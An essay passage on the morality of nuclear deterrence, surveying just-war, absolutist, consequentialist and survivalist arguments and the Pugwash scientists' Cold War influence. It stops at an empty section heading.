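Just-war theory, a tradition of thought about when and how it is right to fight, has two main rules for conduct in war. Discrimination forbids killing civilians intentionally. Proportionality requires that the expected good of an attack outweigh the harm. Destroying a city in revenge clearly breaks the first rule, and most other uses of nuclear weapons would probably break the second.

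Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, wanted to keep both these rules and deterrence. Providence (2019), a Christian magazine about foreign policy, credits two of his books with starting the modern recovery of just-war thinking. He argued in the 1960s that the United States should aim only at military targets. Such attacks would also kill huge numbers of civilians nearby, and he thought the prospect of these deaths would deter the Soviet government, even though the Americans would not be trying to cause them. The Soviet government could also never be sure that the Americans would spare its cities.

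The political theorist Michael Walzer objected in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that planners who rely on civilian deaths to frighten the enemy are responsible for those deaths. This seems right, because the deaths are part of the plan if the deterrent would fail without them.

For a time, Ramsey also allowed leaders to bluff by pretending they might attack cities. He later gave this up, partly because the secret would come out. He also saw that a president who did not intend to attack cities would still need thousands of officers willing to do so. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, made the same point about the chain of command and added that in a democracy nobody could run for office on a promise to bluff. Voters who support deterrence therefore authorize their leaders to intend to use nuclear weapons.

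In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that Western deterrence depended on a public threat to kill civilians, and that a president's private decision to bluff would not change what the country was doing. They held that it is always wrong to intend to kill innocent people, so the United States, Britain and France had to give up their deterrents at once, even if the Soviet Union kept its own. They accepted that this might lead to Soviet domination.

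### Is the intention really what makes it wrong?

McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but thought absolutists opposed it for the wrong reason. If their ban on wrongful intentions has exceptions, preventing a war might be one of them. If it has none, a government that keeps the peace for decades by deterrence does something as wrong as fighting a nuclear war. McMahan thought this conclusion absurd, and noticed that many people who used the absolutist argument did not behave as if they believed it.

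He also imagined two countries facing the same enemy. Leaders in Sinceria firmly intend to retaliate if the enemy attacks. Leaders in Incertia have studied moral philosophy and deliberately left the question open. The enemy senses their doubt, so it is more likely to attack them. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% for Sinceria, which would certainly retaliate, and 4% for Incertia, which would retaliate half the time. The chance of each country using its weapons is then

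- Sinceria: 1% × 100% = 1%
- Incertia: 4% × 50% = 2%.

The wrongful intentions principle condemns only Sinceria, although Incertia is twice as likely to commit the massacre.

Finnis and his co-authors could reply that people become murderers at heart when they choose to kill, however unlikely the killing is. McMahan answered arguments of this kind by saying that the lives of those who would die if deterrence failed matter much more than the moral health of President Reagan or Mrs. Thatcher.

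McMahan instead proposed that it is normally wrong to risk doing wrong, or to support a policy that risks a massacre in one's name. This principle also covers brinkmanship, where a leader need not intend to start a war. But it allows exceptions if giving up deterrence would have much worse results. Whether the threat can be right therefore depends partly on how likely deterrence is to fail, which nobody can estimate well.

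Consequentialists, who judge policies by their results, disagreed about deterrence. Douglas Lackey argued in 1982 that the United States should disarm alone, partly because an attack on a disarmed country would be much smaller than a war between two armed ones. Kavka replied that disarming could make Soviet attack or domination much more likely. Suppose deterrence carries a 2% chance of a war that kills 500 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. If disarmament brings a 10% chance of an attack that kills 50 million, expected deaths fall to 5 million, but if the chance is 30%, they rise to 15 million. These figures leave out the harm of living under a foreign dictatorship. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought no common scale existed for comparing such losses, so neither side could win the argument by calculation.

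### Walzer's permanent emergency

Walzer accepted that deterrence was wrong but thought governments might have to practice it anyway. He wrote, in a sentence McMahan quotes, that "we threaten evil in order not to do it". He argued that when a community faces an imminent danger as terrible as a Nazi victory, its leaders may break even the rule against killing civilians. He called such a danger a "supreme emergency" and thought it had justified some British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when Britain had no other way to fight back. He believed nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition.

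McMahan answered that a country that wants to be sure of never using nuclear weapons can get rid of them. That is a good reply if the aim is to avoid doing evil, but Walzer was also thinking about what an armed enemy might do to a country without them.

The permanence of deterrence is a bigger problem for Walzer. His exception for supreme emergencies is easier to accept for Britain in 1940 because the danger was close and would end. If the exception can last for generations, leaders have much less reason to look for a way out. It is also meant to protect a political community, but a large nuclear war could destroy many communities that had no part in the quarrel. Anyone who thinks one country's survival can justify terrible acts has to explain why the survival of the others does not count against those acts.

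### What about people who threaten no one?

Most of these arguments are about the civilians of an enemy state, but a nuclear famine would also kill people in countries outside the war. Kavka had already warned in his 1978 article that fallout from retaliation might destroy the human race, and in the version in his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) he added "sun-blocking ashes and dust".

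It is hard to see how his example then meets his own conditions, because the retaliation might do far more harm than the attack. Let a be the deaths from the attack and r the extra deaths from retaliation. If intending to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 10% to 1%, it lowers expected deaths only if

1% × (a + r) < 10% × a, or r < 9 × a.

If the attack would kill 100 million people, the intention to retaliate is justified only if retaliation would kill fewer than 900 million more. Retaliation that caused a famine and killed several billion would far exceed that limit. But if the enemy's attack would start such a famine by itself, a threat that prevented the attack would protect outsiders too.

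Killing people in countries outside the conflict is not self-defense. In ordinary self-defense, a person uses force to stop an attacker. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, distinguishes this from deterrent violence, which tries to prevent an attack from starting by frightening people. Nuclear retaliation comes after the attack, and most of its victims have attacked nobody. Destroying missiles that the enemy has not yet fired is closer to self-defense, but that does not justify killing a farmer on another continent who poses no threat.

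The threat to enemy civilians resembles hostage-taking. Ramsey imagined a town that stops reckless driving by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. The roads become safe, but nobody would think the method was acceptable. Walzer answered that nuclear deterrence does not confine its hostages, who can live normal lives and mostly forget the threat.

Even the comparison with hostages fails for people in countries outside the conflict. A hostage is useful because the opponent cares what happens to the hostage. Soviet leaders feared losing Moscow, but the deaths of people in Brazil or Kenya would have added little to that fear. Since endangering outsiders adds almost nothing to deterrence, a government has a strong duty to choose the smallest force that will still deter, and one whose use would produce as little soot as possible, even if it is right to keep nuclear weapons at all.

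The absolutist argument is weak here because nobody intends to starve the bystanders, so the rule of discrimination does not forbid it. Only proportionality and McMahan's principle about risk do. Some people have also suffered without any war. Weiner (2023) writes that deterrence provided an excuse for the contamination and human harm caused by developing the weapons.

Future people cannot agree to the risk either, although they may benefit if deterrence prevents a world war. McMahan (1986) considers someone who thinks Soviet rule would be better than nuclear war and might accept a higher chance of Soviet rule to make nuclear war less likely. This trade looks better when later generations are counted, because extinction would be permanent and a dictatorship might not be. Günther Anders and Jonathan Schell made the loss of humanity's future central to their arguments against the bomb. Philosophers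 disagree about whether people who are never born lose anything, but that question does not arise for children born into the ruins of a nuclear war.

### From conditional acceptance to condemnation

The Catholic Church has moved from tolerating deterrence to condemning it. In 1965, the Second Vatican Council condemned the destruction of whole cities as a crime against God and humanity but did not settle whether governments could keep nuclear weapons to prevent war. Pope John Paul II told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step toward disarmament.

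In their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*, the American bishops wrote that it was wrong to intend to kill innocent people as part of a deterrent strategy, but they gave deterrence "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance". They accepted it only if the weapons served solely to prevent others from using theirs, the United States sought a sufficient arsenal rather than superiority, and deterrence led toward disarmament. McMahan thought the bishops' principles should have led them to reject deterrence outright. Their position makes more sense as a judgment that sudden disarmament would be dangerous, but in that case they were weighing consequences as well as judging intentions.

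Pope Francis withdrew the church's tolerance of nuclear deterrence in November 2017, when he said that the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession" should be firmly condemned. The Vatican had already joined the new treaty banning them. In Hiroshima two years later, he called possession immoral, and on the flight home he said this should go into the Catechism, the church's official summary of its teaching. He had not changed the text when he died in April 2025. His successor, Leo XIV, also rejects deterrence. In his message for the World Day of Peace on January 1, 2026, he criticized it for basing relations between countries on fear and domination instead of law, justice and trust.

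The church now says that possessing nuclear weapons is wrong, but its diplomats still work for disarmament through negotiation, which takes time. Barrie Paskins, a British philosopher whom McMahan discusses, defended gradual disarmament by comparing deterrence to an affair with someone who might commit suicide if it ended suddenly. The affair is wrong, but ending it overnight would also be wrong. McMahan replied that nobody would accept a gradual withdrawal from actually burning cities, so people who accept a gradual withdrawal from deterrence cannot really think it is as wrong as burning cities.

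## What did philosophers of human survival say against deterrence?

Most of the moral debate about deterrence concerned what one government may threaten to do to another country's people. A smaller group of writers asked whether any national purpose could justify risking humanity's survival. They explained well what strategists had left out, but had much more trouble showing that a world without deterrence would be safer.

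### Can a bomb be a means to an end?

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought people could no longer imagine what they were able to make. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, an essay from 1957, he wrote that we can repent the murder of one person and perhaps imagine the murder of ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand people gives us no difficulty. In notes he wrote for Berlin students in 1959, republished in Spanish as *Tesis para la Era Atómica*, he called such acts "supraliminal", meaning that they are too big to cause a reaction, just as a subliminal stimulus is too small. He concluded that people had a duty to be more afraid. He also denied that politicians and generals had any special competence in the matter, since their imaginations were as limited as everyone else's.

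American war planning partly supports Anders. The nuclear war plan SIOP-62 frightened Eisenhower, so at least one leader could feel some of the fear Anders called for, but the plan took effect anyway.

Anders's argument against deterrence itself was that the bomb cannot be a means to an end. A means disappears into its purpose, he argued, as a road does when the traveler arrives, but the bomb's effect would be greater than any purpose and would destroy that purpose along with everything else. He also rejected the claim that the bomb existed only to deter, arguing that nobody had ever made a product solely so that it would not be used, and that the United States had already used the bomb twice.

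This argument proves less than Anders wanted. It fits a war that destroys everyone, but the United States used the two bombs of 1945 as a means of ending a war, and its purposes survived. The argument also fails to distinguish threatening to use the bomb from exploding it. If country A keeps its province by threatening country B, the threat has worked without an explosion. Anders admitted that a mere threat had sometimes been enough. He could still say that a policy of threats always carries some chance of an explosion, but then we need to know how large that chance is, and we cannot learn that from the meaning of the word "means".

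He also did not think disarmament would end the danger. Governments could destroy every bomb and every factory, but people would still know how to build them, so the goal had to be "never to use the thing". A defender of deterrence can share that goal and disagree only about how to reach it.

Anders called the present the last age because he thought the possibility of self-extinction could end only with extinction. In *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight*, Brewer (2026) argues that Anders contradicts himself here, since he discovered that particular events can change the basic conditions of human life but also disavowed this. If the invention of the bomb could change those conditions, some later event might change them too.

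### Destruction or domination

Karl Jaspers, another German philosopher, had lived through the Nazi period with a Jewish wife. In *The Atom Bomb and the Future of Man* (1958), he wrote that the bomb could end all life and that totalitarian rule could end all life worth living. He hoped that a change in how people thought would spare them from having to choose between these dangers. But he refused to say that survival must always come first, because he believed people could rightly risk life itself for freedom.

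We can write his choice as a trade. Let a free future be worth 1, extinction 0, and a future under total domination u. If giving up deterrence raises the chance of domination by x and lowers the chance of extinction by y, it is worth doing if

y > x × (1 − u).

Suppose x is 10 percentage points. If u, the value of life under domination, is close to 0, y has to be almost 10 points. If u is 0.8, y only has to be above 2 points.

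The most persuasive of Anders's four replies to Jaspers amounts to saying that u is higher than Jaspers thought. He wrote that political conditions change, while atomic war rules out any further change. The Soviet Union had already become less murderous after Stalin's death in 1953, and it dissolved in 1991. Jaspers could have replied that it fell partly because freer countries survived outside it, and that a regime ruling the whole world would have no such rivals.

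Anders's other three points are weaker. He noted that the Americans who dropped the first bombs had not been in danger of totalitarian rule, and that the argument dated from the American nuclear monopoly and had since become suicidal. He also said that threatening annihilation was itself totalitarian because it turned the planet into one inescapable concentration camp. That is badly exaggerated, since people in the West could vote, travel and campaign against the bomb, as Anders did.

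The trade looks different for people outside the two blocs. A farmer in Peru in 1958 had little reason to fear Soviet rule, so x was close to zero, but he might have starved after a war fought to prevent that rule.

### Chicken with passengers

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose 1955 manifesto against nuclear war Einstein had signed, compared brinkmanship to the game of chicken in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). He wrote that people condemn boys who drive at each other, although the boys risk only their own lives. Statesmen who do the same risk hundreds of millions of other people's lives, and each side praises its own for skill and courage. Russell thought the game might end harmlessly a few times, but he expected that sooner or later neither government would accept the shame of swerving.

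Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to the game of chicken to argue against it, but strategists used the comparison to work out how to win. Herman Kahn observed that a driver could win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver could see it, and chicken became a standard model in game theory.

The comparison overlooks that a teenager can stay at home, while a government whose rival is already driving toward it can only swerve or hold its course. If it always swerves, the rival has a strong reason to challenge it again. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb, Russell himself thought it should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. By 1959, he wanted both governments to swerve together by negotiating. This was sensible advice, but it left open what either government should do if the other refused.

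### A fraction of infinity

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) asked readers to compare two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and perhaps repopulate the world. In the other, a substance makes everyone sterile but does no other harm, so humanity dies out without anyone's life being cut short. Schell called the loss of all future generations the "second death", to distinguish it from the deaths of people alive today. He borrowed Hannah Arendt's idea of a "common world" of institutions, knowledge and art that outlasts each person who enters it, and argued that extinction would destroy this too.

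Anders had used the same phrase in 1959 for humanity's ancestors, who would die a second time if nobody was left to remember them. According to *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2021), Anders backed the charge when a German magazine accused Schell of plagiarism, but a court cleared Schell.

Schell argued that people must act as though they knew nuclear war would end the species, though he did not claim this was certain. Much of his evidence concerned damage to the ozone layer, and he admitted that the effects might be moderate. But the stake is infinite, he wrote, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity, so people have "no right to gamble."

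Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, called this "a verbal sleight-of-hand", as van Munster and Sylvest report. He was right, because if the loss is infinite, a 1% chance of it and a one-in-a-billion chance have the same expected loss, so nobody could have a reason to prefer the safer of two policies. And no policy brings the chance to zero. Schell himself thought that countries could rebuild their arsenals, perhaps within months of destroying them.

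Treating extinction as certain can even count against disarmament. Suppose that deterrence carries a 0.2% chance of nuclear war each year, and that a disarmed world carries a 0.5% chance that somebody rebuilds a few bombs and uses them. If either war would surely end humanity, deterrence is safer. Now suppose that a war with large arsenals has a 1% chance of causing extinction and a war with a few rebuilt bombs has a 0.01% chance. The yearly risks of extinction are then

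- deterrence: 0.2% × 1% = 0.002%
- disarmament: 0.5% × 0.01% = 0.00005%.

Disarmament is now 40 times safer. All these numbers are invented, but they suggest that Schell's case is stronger without the infinity. He only needed to claim that losing every later generation would be far worse than losing billions of people, so even small differences in extinction risk matter a great deal. Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction* finds "not one false move" in his chapter on the second death, but the argument about infinity is in the previous chapter.

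Schell also thought that deterrence had two irreconcilable purposes. It was meant to save the species by frightening everyone out of using nuclear weapons, and to serve the nation by letting its government use the same threat to defend its interests. He called this a contradiction, because nobody can both intend to do something and intend not to do it. That overstates the logical conflict, since Kavka's country intends to retaliate so that it never has to. But the two purposes do lead to different policies in practice, because a government that cared only about preventing nuclear war would have little reason to threaten one over Berlin.

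Schell also noticed that deterrence discourages discussion of itself. An official who admits that retaliation would be pointless weakens the threat, so Schell compared this to unilateral disarmament.

*The Fate of the Earth* closes by calling for the abolition of sovereign states. The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) observed that this part was considerably shorter than the other two. In *The Abolition* (1984), Schell accepted that world government was out of reach and proposed eliminating the weapons while keeping deterrence. Each country would hold back because it knew the others could rebuild their weapons. Schelling later treated the same ability to rebuild as a reason to fear disarmament.

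### Did the weapons drive the governments?

The English historian E. P. Thompson (1980), in *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, looked for the danger in institutions as well as in people's thinking. He used "exterminism" for the features of a society that push it toward "the extermination of multitudes", whether or not its leaders want that. Its base was the weapons system and everyone who researched, built, guarded and justified the weapons. He wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union did not just have military-industrial complexes but were themselves such complexes. Thompson thought the Cold War might have begun for reasons that made sense to each side but had since become self-perpetuating.

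Thompson gave examples of the money involved. In the 1981 American budget, research on one missile, the MX, received $1.5 billion, more than the combined research budgets of three government departments and three health and environmental agencies. Britain was spending £1,000 million on a program called Chevaline, partly to keep the scientists at its weapons laboratory occupied. He told his fellow socialists that exterminism was not a "class issue" but a "human issue".

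The critic Raymond Williams, in *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament*, thought this attributed too much to the weapons. Marx had written that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Thompson had asked what kind of society the missile factories would produce, but Williams wanted to know who had produced the factories. Governments had deliberately sought the atomic bomb and paid for it, and they were already burning cities from the air when they built it. The bomb therefore extended what an existing social order was already doing. Another reply from the left, Verso Books' *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence*, accepted Thompson's complaint that socialists had produced no original analysis of the arms race.

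Events since then mostly support Williams. Thompson, who also campaigned for a Europe without nuclear weapons, expected the superpowers to collide within two decades. He thought the arrival of American cruise missiles in Western Europe in 1983 might be the point of no return. Four years later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy those missiles, which showed that political leaders could reverse a process Thompson feared was becoming permanent. He had written that he hoped somebody would refute him. He was still right that arms programs create their own supporters, as McNamara found when he tried to limit the Minuteman force.

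### Billiard balls and eggs

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, objects that so few people decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. In 1974, Nixon told members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and in 25 minutes millions of people would be dead. Scarry argues that the US Constitution left declarations of war to Congress and spread arms through the population so that no leader could fight without the consent of many people.

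Requiring a congressional vote before any first use would meet much of her objection without abolishing the weapons. Congress would not have time to vote in the minutes before enemy missiles arrived, but a country with missiles in submarines does not have to respond that quickly. The vote would still represent only Americans, even if it were unanimous.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that people accept a state largely because it protects them, and that a state cannot protect its people from a nuclear war. Realists, who think states have to look after themselves because there is no world government, often picture states as billiard balls that collide and bounce off each other. Deudney says nuclear weapons have made states more like eggs, which break when they collide.

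Many early writers who saw the problem this way wanted a world state, which in Deudney's terms is just a bigger ball. He fears that it could become a tyranny that nobody could escape. He would prefer something like an egg carton, in which states continue to exist but restrain one another. Its main parts would be:

- governments account for all the material that can fuel a bomb, which would fit in a high school gymnasium, and stop making more
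- they dismantle their deployed weapons and keep the means of rebuilding them at hardened sites that they all monitor
- more than one authority has to agree before anyone uses a nuclear weapon
- countries open their weapons laboratories and tests to one another.

He even suggests that leaders might occasionally gather to watch a nuclear explosion from the closest safe distance, which would be one way to widen their imaginations, as Anders wanted.

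Deudney's union would let members withdraw and would have almost no force of its own to stop a member that rearmed. If one country could rebuild its weapons in 20 days and its rival needed 30, the first would be the only armed state for ten days. The monitored sites are meant to keep rebuilding times equal, but governments would have to trust that nobody had found a faster way to rebuild.

These ideas have influenced at least one nuclear government. Deudney describes how official Soviet Marxism under Gorbachev came to put the interests of the human species before those of any class, and he thinks such ideas helped shape the agreements that ended the Cold War. Historians still argue about how much the ideas mattered compared with the Soviet Union's problems.

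### From nine nuclear states to none

Some realists accepted much of the diagnosis. Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential, wrote in the 1960s that nuclear weapons were too destructive to serve the purposes of nation-states. He thought that only a world state could solve the problem, but that one would be impossible until people felt the loyalty to the world that they felt to their countries. The Harvard group that described the "crystal ball effect" concluded that "living with nuclear weapons is our only hope", as quoted by Van Munster and Sylvest.

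The realists' objection is hardest to answer when it concerns the transition to disarmament. Even if a world without nuclear weapons would be safer, nobody has shown how to get there without going through a more dangerous period first. Cheating becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink, and governments would have to make the deepest cuts while they still distrusted one another. But keeping nuclear weapons isn't safe either, because even a small yearly risk of nuclear war adds up over centuries.

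Kjølv Egeland (2021), in *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*, suspects that this kind of caution has become a way of avoiding change. By ideology he means a mental map that people use to navigate politics, not necessarily a delusion or a lie. In the ideology he describes, a world without nuclear weapons is the distant goal that justifies present arrangements. But people who hold it also believe that states naturally want nuclear weapons and that almost any large change is dangerous, so they could never reach that goal by following it. Governments that opposed a ban on the weapons liked to call themselves practical. Australia's delegation told the United Nations in 2015 that Australians were known as "pragmatists, not ideologues". Yet Egeland writes that after more than fifty years, governments had not completed any of the practical steps they recommended, such as a full test ban or a ban on producing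 material for bombs.

But governments might also talk about abolition and do little because they have good reasons to fear the alternatives. Rejecting a step that would have required little sacrifice is better evidence for Egeland's explanation than refusing to disarm. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon for seven years when the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999. Opponents worried about cheating and about whether old warheads would still work. But joining would not have required the country to give up any weapons, so fear of a dangerous transition does not explain the vote very well.

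## Could scientists speak for humanity across the Cold War divide?

In 1955, Bertrand Russell, who also wrote against brinkmanship, persuaded leading scientists to warn both blocs together. Two years later, their appeal led to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and American scientists talked privately about nuclear weapons for the rest of the Cold War. There is good evidence that these talks changed some scientists' minds, but weaker evidence that they changed government policy. In the best-documented case of influence, on missile defense, scientists argued for making deterrence safer, which some Pugwash members thought betrayed the original appeal.

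### Eleven signatures

In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with much more force than its designers expected. Fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. The crew fell ill and one man died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the accident made people around the world afraid of fallout. That December, Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril". He then wanted scientists to make an authoritative statement about what a nuclear war would do, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*.

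Russell, a fierce critic of communism, worked closely on the Russell-Einstein Manifesto with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and a communist. Einstein signed it a week before he died. The eleven signers came from the United States, Britain, France, Japan and Poland, but none came from the Soviet Union. Nine of them had won Nobel Prizes.

Bertrand Russell released the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* in London on July 9, 1955. The signers said they were speaking "not as members of this or that nation, continent, or creed" but as members of a species that might not survive. They asked readers to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". They wanted governments to give up war itself, because they expected both sides to make hydrogen bombs again as soon as a war began, whatever they had promised in peacetime.

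Even the signers of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto did not entirely set aside their political differences. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, added a note that any agreement on nuclear weapons should come with balanced cuts in all armaments, which mattered to Western governments because the Soviet army was so large. Joliot-Curie wanted to renounce war only as a way of settling disputes between states, which did not rule out revolutions.

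### Twenty-two scientists in a fishing village

Four days after the launch, the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton wrote to Russell offering to pay for a conference, as Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* recounts. The organizers had thought of meeting in India, but Eaton insisted on his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including China and the Soviet Union, met there in July 1957. Russell sent a recorded message. Anne Eaton (1957), Eaton's hostess and future wife, wrote to her father, "We have met the Soviets and they are ours."

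The organizers invited people as individuals, not as representatives of governments, and participants talked in private. This let a scientist try out an idea without committing anyone to it. The participants then published a statement of their main conclusions.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born British physicist and the youngest signer of the manifesto, did most of the organizing and was secretary general until 1973. He had worked on the American bomb during the war because, as he explains in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001), he thought only the threat of retaliation would deter Hitler from using one. He left the project in late 1944, when he learned that the German program had failed, and spent the rest of his life trying to abolish the bomb.

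Pugwash was never a cross-section of humanity. A small committee chose who could attend, and from 1962 three nuclear powers held six of its nine seats, with two each for Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Eastern and Western Europe had one each, and India and Japan shared one. The committee had already broken with Eaton, because many Americans thought his peace campaigning was pro-Soviet. In the 1960s the host country's academy of sciences paid for each conference, which gave governments more influence.

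### What governments wanted from the meetings

British officials at first thought the Pugwash conferences were little better than communist fronts. The historian Lawrence Wittner read their files for History News Network's *The Political Rehabilitation of Joseph Rotblat*. In 1958, when Rotblat asked John Cockcroft of the Atomic Energy Authority whom to invite, Cockcroft and the Foreign Office arranged for a firm supporter of government policy to go. In 1960, the Foreign Office hoped to replace the British Pugwash committee altogether. Rotblat resisted its suggestions about topics and guests, and in 1963 an official complained that he was "no doubt jealous of his independence and scientific integrity". By then the government had decided the meetings were useful, partly for "educating" Soviet experts, and in 1964 it gave Rotblat an official honor.

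The Soviet government selected its delegates and hoped they would spread its views. China chose its delegates for political reliability, briefed them before each meeting and questioned them afterward. It stopped taking part in 1964, the year of its first nuclear test.

Western delegates were freer, but many had close ties to their governments. In Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*, the historian John Krige points out that Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, would express the views common in official Washington without coaching. The State Department also barred members of an official arms control advisory board from holding separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

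Government interest limited what some participants could say, but it also gave the scientists an audience. A Soviet official who reported on a meeting had to explain the American arguments to his superiors.

### Black boxes and the test ban

In the early 1960s, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, which can resemble earthquakes. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but the Soviet government feared spying. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, scientists from both countries proposed "black boxes", sealed instruments that would record tremors without an inspector present. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year.

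The black-box idea from the private 1962 meeting reached national leaders within months, but it did not produce an agreement because the Americans wanted more inspections. British Pugwash (2025) credits the meeting with influencing the 1963 treaty. It did influence the negotiations, but governments reached agreement by banning tests everywhere except underground, which made black boxes unnecessary and left out the problem the scientists had tried to solve. The scientists may have helped more by warning about fallout, as many others did, and Krige suggests historians should investigate this.

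Some participants credited Pugwash with much more. In a 1972 report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, listed six agreements that he thought had come from Pugwash proposals, including the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) reproduces parts of the report from a Soviet archive. Because Millionshchikov was writing for the Academy, the report was not publicity for foreigners, but he was trying to justify continued government support.

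### Who persuaded whom about missile defense?

In 1964, American scientists warned Soviet colleagues that missile defenses would speed up the arms race and proposed a treaty to limit them (von Hippel, 1989). The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply skeptical in January but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits while a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders learned of their disagreement.

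Rani Martin (2022) examined each step between these conversations and the ABM Treaty of 1972, relying mostly on research by Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell. She found strong evidence that the Americans persuaded some Soviet scientists, but only weak evidence that those scientists changed their government's policy. She found no evidence that the idea came from the conferences, since the Americans had worked it out beforehand.

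Soviet leaders may have stopped believing that missile defenses would work. If so, they would have given up little by accepting limits, and they would probably have signed anyway to get an agreement. If they were still hopeful about the technology, the scientists' advice could have been crucial. Martin thinks these two possibilities are about equally likely. Soviet leaders could also have heard the case against missile defense from American officials, so the chance that the treaty depended on Pugwash is probably below one half.

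### Velikhov and the seismic stations

Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist, accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser after Gorbachev took power the following March. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), by three physicists who worked with Velikhov, tells the story. By the mid-1980s, scientists had several channels besides Pugwash, including direct talks between the Soviet Academy and American groups.

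Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but Reagan did not join him. In May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that the council and the Soviet Academy run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov got approval over a weekend. On July 9, American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan to set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk site.

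They brought instruments that could record higher frequencies than those normally used to study earthquakes. Higher frequencies can reveal nuclear tests that are hidden at lower ones. In 1979, a Norwegian station's recording showed a distant earthquake at low frequencies and a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan at higher frequencies.

Scientists arranged for foreigners to monitor a main Soviet test site from these stations, even though the Soviet government had long resisted inspections. The stations' effect on American policy is less certain. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to halt tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. The three physicists think Soviet openness had a "dramatic impact" on the House. The timing fits, but Democrats already controlled the House, and Congress did not force a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

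Soviet scientists also advised their government on Reagan's missile defense program. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, led studies that recommended cheap countermeasures instead of building a Soviet version. In April 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists told his hosts in Moscow that if both sides began to disarm, American support for the program would disappear. In early 1987, Gorbachev stopped making limits on missile defense a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Stone had recommended something close to this, but others, including the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, gave Gorbachev similar advice.

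Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* disputes the view that such activists had negligible influence and that the Reagan administration deserves all the credit for ending the Cold War. Part of his explanation is that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them unusual access, and convincing a few people in Moscow could be enough, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups.

### Co-optation, or the most that anyone could do?

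The manifesto's signers had wanted to end war. By the early 1960s, American and Soviet members of Pugwash were discussing how to keep deterrence stable, and some of their Japanese colleagues said that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war betrayed the manifesto. The Soviet members had not initially shared the American theory of deterrence, and Evangelista and colleagues note that the Americans worked hard to persuade them of it. Through its discussions of missile defense, Pugwash brought that theory to the Soviet Union.

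Krige describes how a left-wing dissident group became a "politically more orthodox hybrid". He also warns against assuming that only the dissidents had a conscience. Hans Bethe, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, probably felt just as strong a duty to prevent war.

"Co-optation" is too strong if it means that governments took over. Rotblat kept the Foreign Office from choosing his agenda, and many members sincerely saw stable deterrence as a step toward disarmament. But officials did not need to control the conferences, because they could ignore any proposal they disliked. Martin concludes that the scientists had an opportunity on missile defense because Soviet leaders already had other reasons to want limits. Nobody had a similar opportunity to abolish nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

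On missile defense, then, the members who accepted deterrence probably did about as much as anyone could. Abolitionists could support the test ban and the seismic stations without compromise, because neither required them to accept deterrence. Compromise did more harm in public debate, because it is hard to warn that nuclear weapons endanger the species while advising two governments on how to keep each other's cities exposed to them. Pugwash had also set out to educate the public, but its private meetings did little to achieve this, and few people had heard of it before 1995.

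Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world politics and, eventually, to eliminate them. The citation thus recognized the aims of both arms controllers and abolitionists. In his Nobel lecture, Rotblat repeated the Russell-Einstein Manifesto's appeal to remember our humanity.

### The appeals of 2025

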